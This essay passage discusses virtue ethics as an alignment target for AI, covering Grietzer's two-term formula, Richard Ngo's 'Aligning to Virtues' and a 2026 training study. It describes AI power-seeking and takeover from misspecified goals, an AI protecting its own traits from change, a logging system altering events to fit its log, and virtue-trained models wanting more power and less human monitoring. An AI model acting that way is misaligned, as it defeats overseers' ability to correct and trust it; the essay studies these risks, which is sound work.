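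A reader of *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Virtue*, the newsletter version of Grietzer's essay, objected that if a machine's nature is to optimise, the slogan becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. If machines have some other kind of excellence, the reader argued, Grietzer needs to explain what it is and why it would resemble human virtue. The reader also thought that imposing human virtues on machines was inconsistent with Grietzer's view that outsiders shouldn't override a practice's own methods.

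The formula doesn't require x to come from the machine's nature, so a designer can choose honesty as x. But the designer then needs a separate reason for that choice, because a machine could also promote a bad quality by acting with it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly argues that stable dispositions in AI systems could be directed at deception or domination as easily as at good ends. It describes Aristotle's ethics as "a theory of formation, not a ready-made objective function".

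### Can virtue guide every decision?

Others doubt that virtues provide a general way of making decisions. The LessWrong discussion *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven AIs* starts from the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. An AI meant to maximise human flourishing but given a slightly wrong goal might take over the world to achieve it. The post asks whether the same danger exists for an AI that is meant to be a loyal friend but turns out slightly different. Such an AI would still pursue outcomes, for instance when organising a birthday party, but only as part of being a friend.

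One commenter replied that pursuing outcomes is a general method for turning intelligence into action, in which an agent predicts what each option would lead to and picks the best. The commenter knew of no equivalent method for virtue, and thought a programmer would have to specify what a loyal friend does in each situation. Another commenter objected that Aristotle's virtues include practical wisdom, which involves predicting consequences. The first commenter answered that a procedure can use predictions without being a general rule for choosing.

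The two-term formula provides such a rule, since the agent can rate every option it thinks of and choose the one with the highest total. It also helps answer a question raised later in the discussion, whether a powerful virtuous agent would work hard now to be more virtuous in the future, or act virtuously now and accept that it will be less able to do so later. If the range of g is close to zero, the agent mostly acts virtuously now. As the range grows, the agent gives up more present virtue for future virtue, and its reasons for seeking power return.

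The discussion also gives accurate logging as an example of conduct that is hard to describe as a goal. A system that tries to minimise the difference between events and its log may change the events to match what it has written. A process term can instead rate the act of copying events into the log, so the system gains nothing by changing them.

Several commenters argued over whether a virtuous agent has a utility function. One claimed that anything that makes decisions implies a utility function. Another replied that this is true only in a trivial sense, because many policies don't maximise any interesting function of the states of the world. Grietzer concedes that his agents can be described as maximising expected utility, but says the utility function would look unnatural and involve complicated relations between actions and outcomes. Such a description, like consequentialising in moral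 philosophy, doesn't explain how the agent deliberates.

He therefore defines consequentialist agents more narrowly. The utility such an agent assigns to a complete history of the world depends very little on whether that history includes the action it is considering, with everything else held constant. An agent with ranges of 10 and 3 doesn't fit, because the honesty of its present action can change its total by 10 points out of a possible 13. An agent with ranges of 0.1 and 3 would come close. So whether an agent counts as a consequentialist also depends on the ratio between the two ranges.

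### Virtues as a target for training

In *Aligning to Virtues*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a broader case for virtues, without a formula, by comparing them with three other training targets. An AI that pursues good consequences has a reason to gain power, which brings it into conflict with people who disagree with it or don't trust it. An AI that follows fixed rules is safer but less flexible, and people will fight over who sets the rules. An obedient AI will help its users harm others.

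Ngo thinks virtues are a useful extension of rules. Someone who follows a rule against lying may still mislead people, whereas an honest person tries to make sure others understand them correctly. He also expects virtues to be harder to argue away, since someone who weighs consequences can justify a white lie more easily than someone strongly committed to honesty.

The main drawback Ngo acknowledges is that virtues give an AI more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether the training has worked. A single lie shows that an AI has broken a rule against lying. But if an AI negotiator trained to be virtuous withholds a fact, it may have weighed honesty against kindness sensibly, or it may not care about honesty at all. Ngo replies that AI systems will have more leeway anyway, so developers may as well plan for it.

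Commenters raised other problems. People may agree on the names of virtues but disagree about how to apply them. An AI could redescribe a situation to suit itself, for example by deciding that its opponent is dishonourable and that attacking him is therefore just. And if developers could reliably instil honesty as people intend it, they could perhaps instil concern for humanity directly. One defender replied that we have some idea of how to raise virtuous people, but not of how to raise good consequentialists.

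Another commenter suggested giving a virtuous AI a utility function over its own character instead of the state of the world. This resembles the second term of Grietzer's formula without the first. The commenter expected such an AI to protect its good traits from change, and saw this as useful. But without a strong preference for acting well now, the AI could also behave in the way that made Grietzer reject maximising lifetime transparency.

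Developers could use the two-term formula to test for one kind of failure by offering an agent larger and larger future benefits for a dishonest act and measuring the largest loss of present honesty it accepts. But they can't assume that training will produce an agent that fits the formula. The 2023 post uses the formula to describe how part of an agent behaves, though the formula needn't exist explicitly inside the agent. The post also leaves open whether rewarding honest actions would be enough to produce the two-term structure.

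Grietzer has since sought to test his ideas on language models. In his funding proposal, *Virtue Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics*, he proposes to turn them into testable guidelines for training. According to the proposal's updates, experiments with Joel Lehman are in progress.

The closest experimental evidence so far concerns a much broader idea of virtue. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on three sets of written principles. One set described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, another described an agent subordinate to human authority, and the third described a generally helpful and harmless assistant. For each set, a language model criticised and revised answers to fit the principles, and the researchers trained models on the revised answers. They tested whether the models would help with ordinary misuse, such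 as making weapons or spreading misinformation, and whether they showed tendencies that could be dangerous in a much more capable system, such as wanting more power or less human monitoring.

The virtuous models did especially well on ordinary misuse, but showed more of the dangerous tendencies with more training. The subordinate models showed the fewest dangerous tendencies, but were the most willing to help with misuse. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of safety trade off against each other.

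These results aren't a test of Grietzer's formula. The virtuous agent's principles included autonomy, self-worth and the pursuit of excellence as well as honesty and justice, so part of the effect may come from training the models to value their independence. The tests also counted a willingness to stand one's ground as a risk, though an honest agent sometimes has to do that. The results are still a reason to choose x carefully. If x includes developing one's own abilities, an agent can seek more resources and less supervision while acting x-ingly, and the cap on sacrifices of present x-ness won't prevent this.
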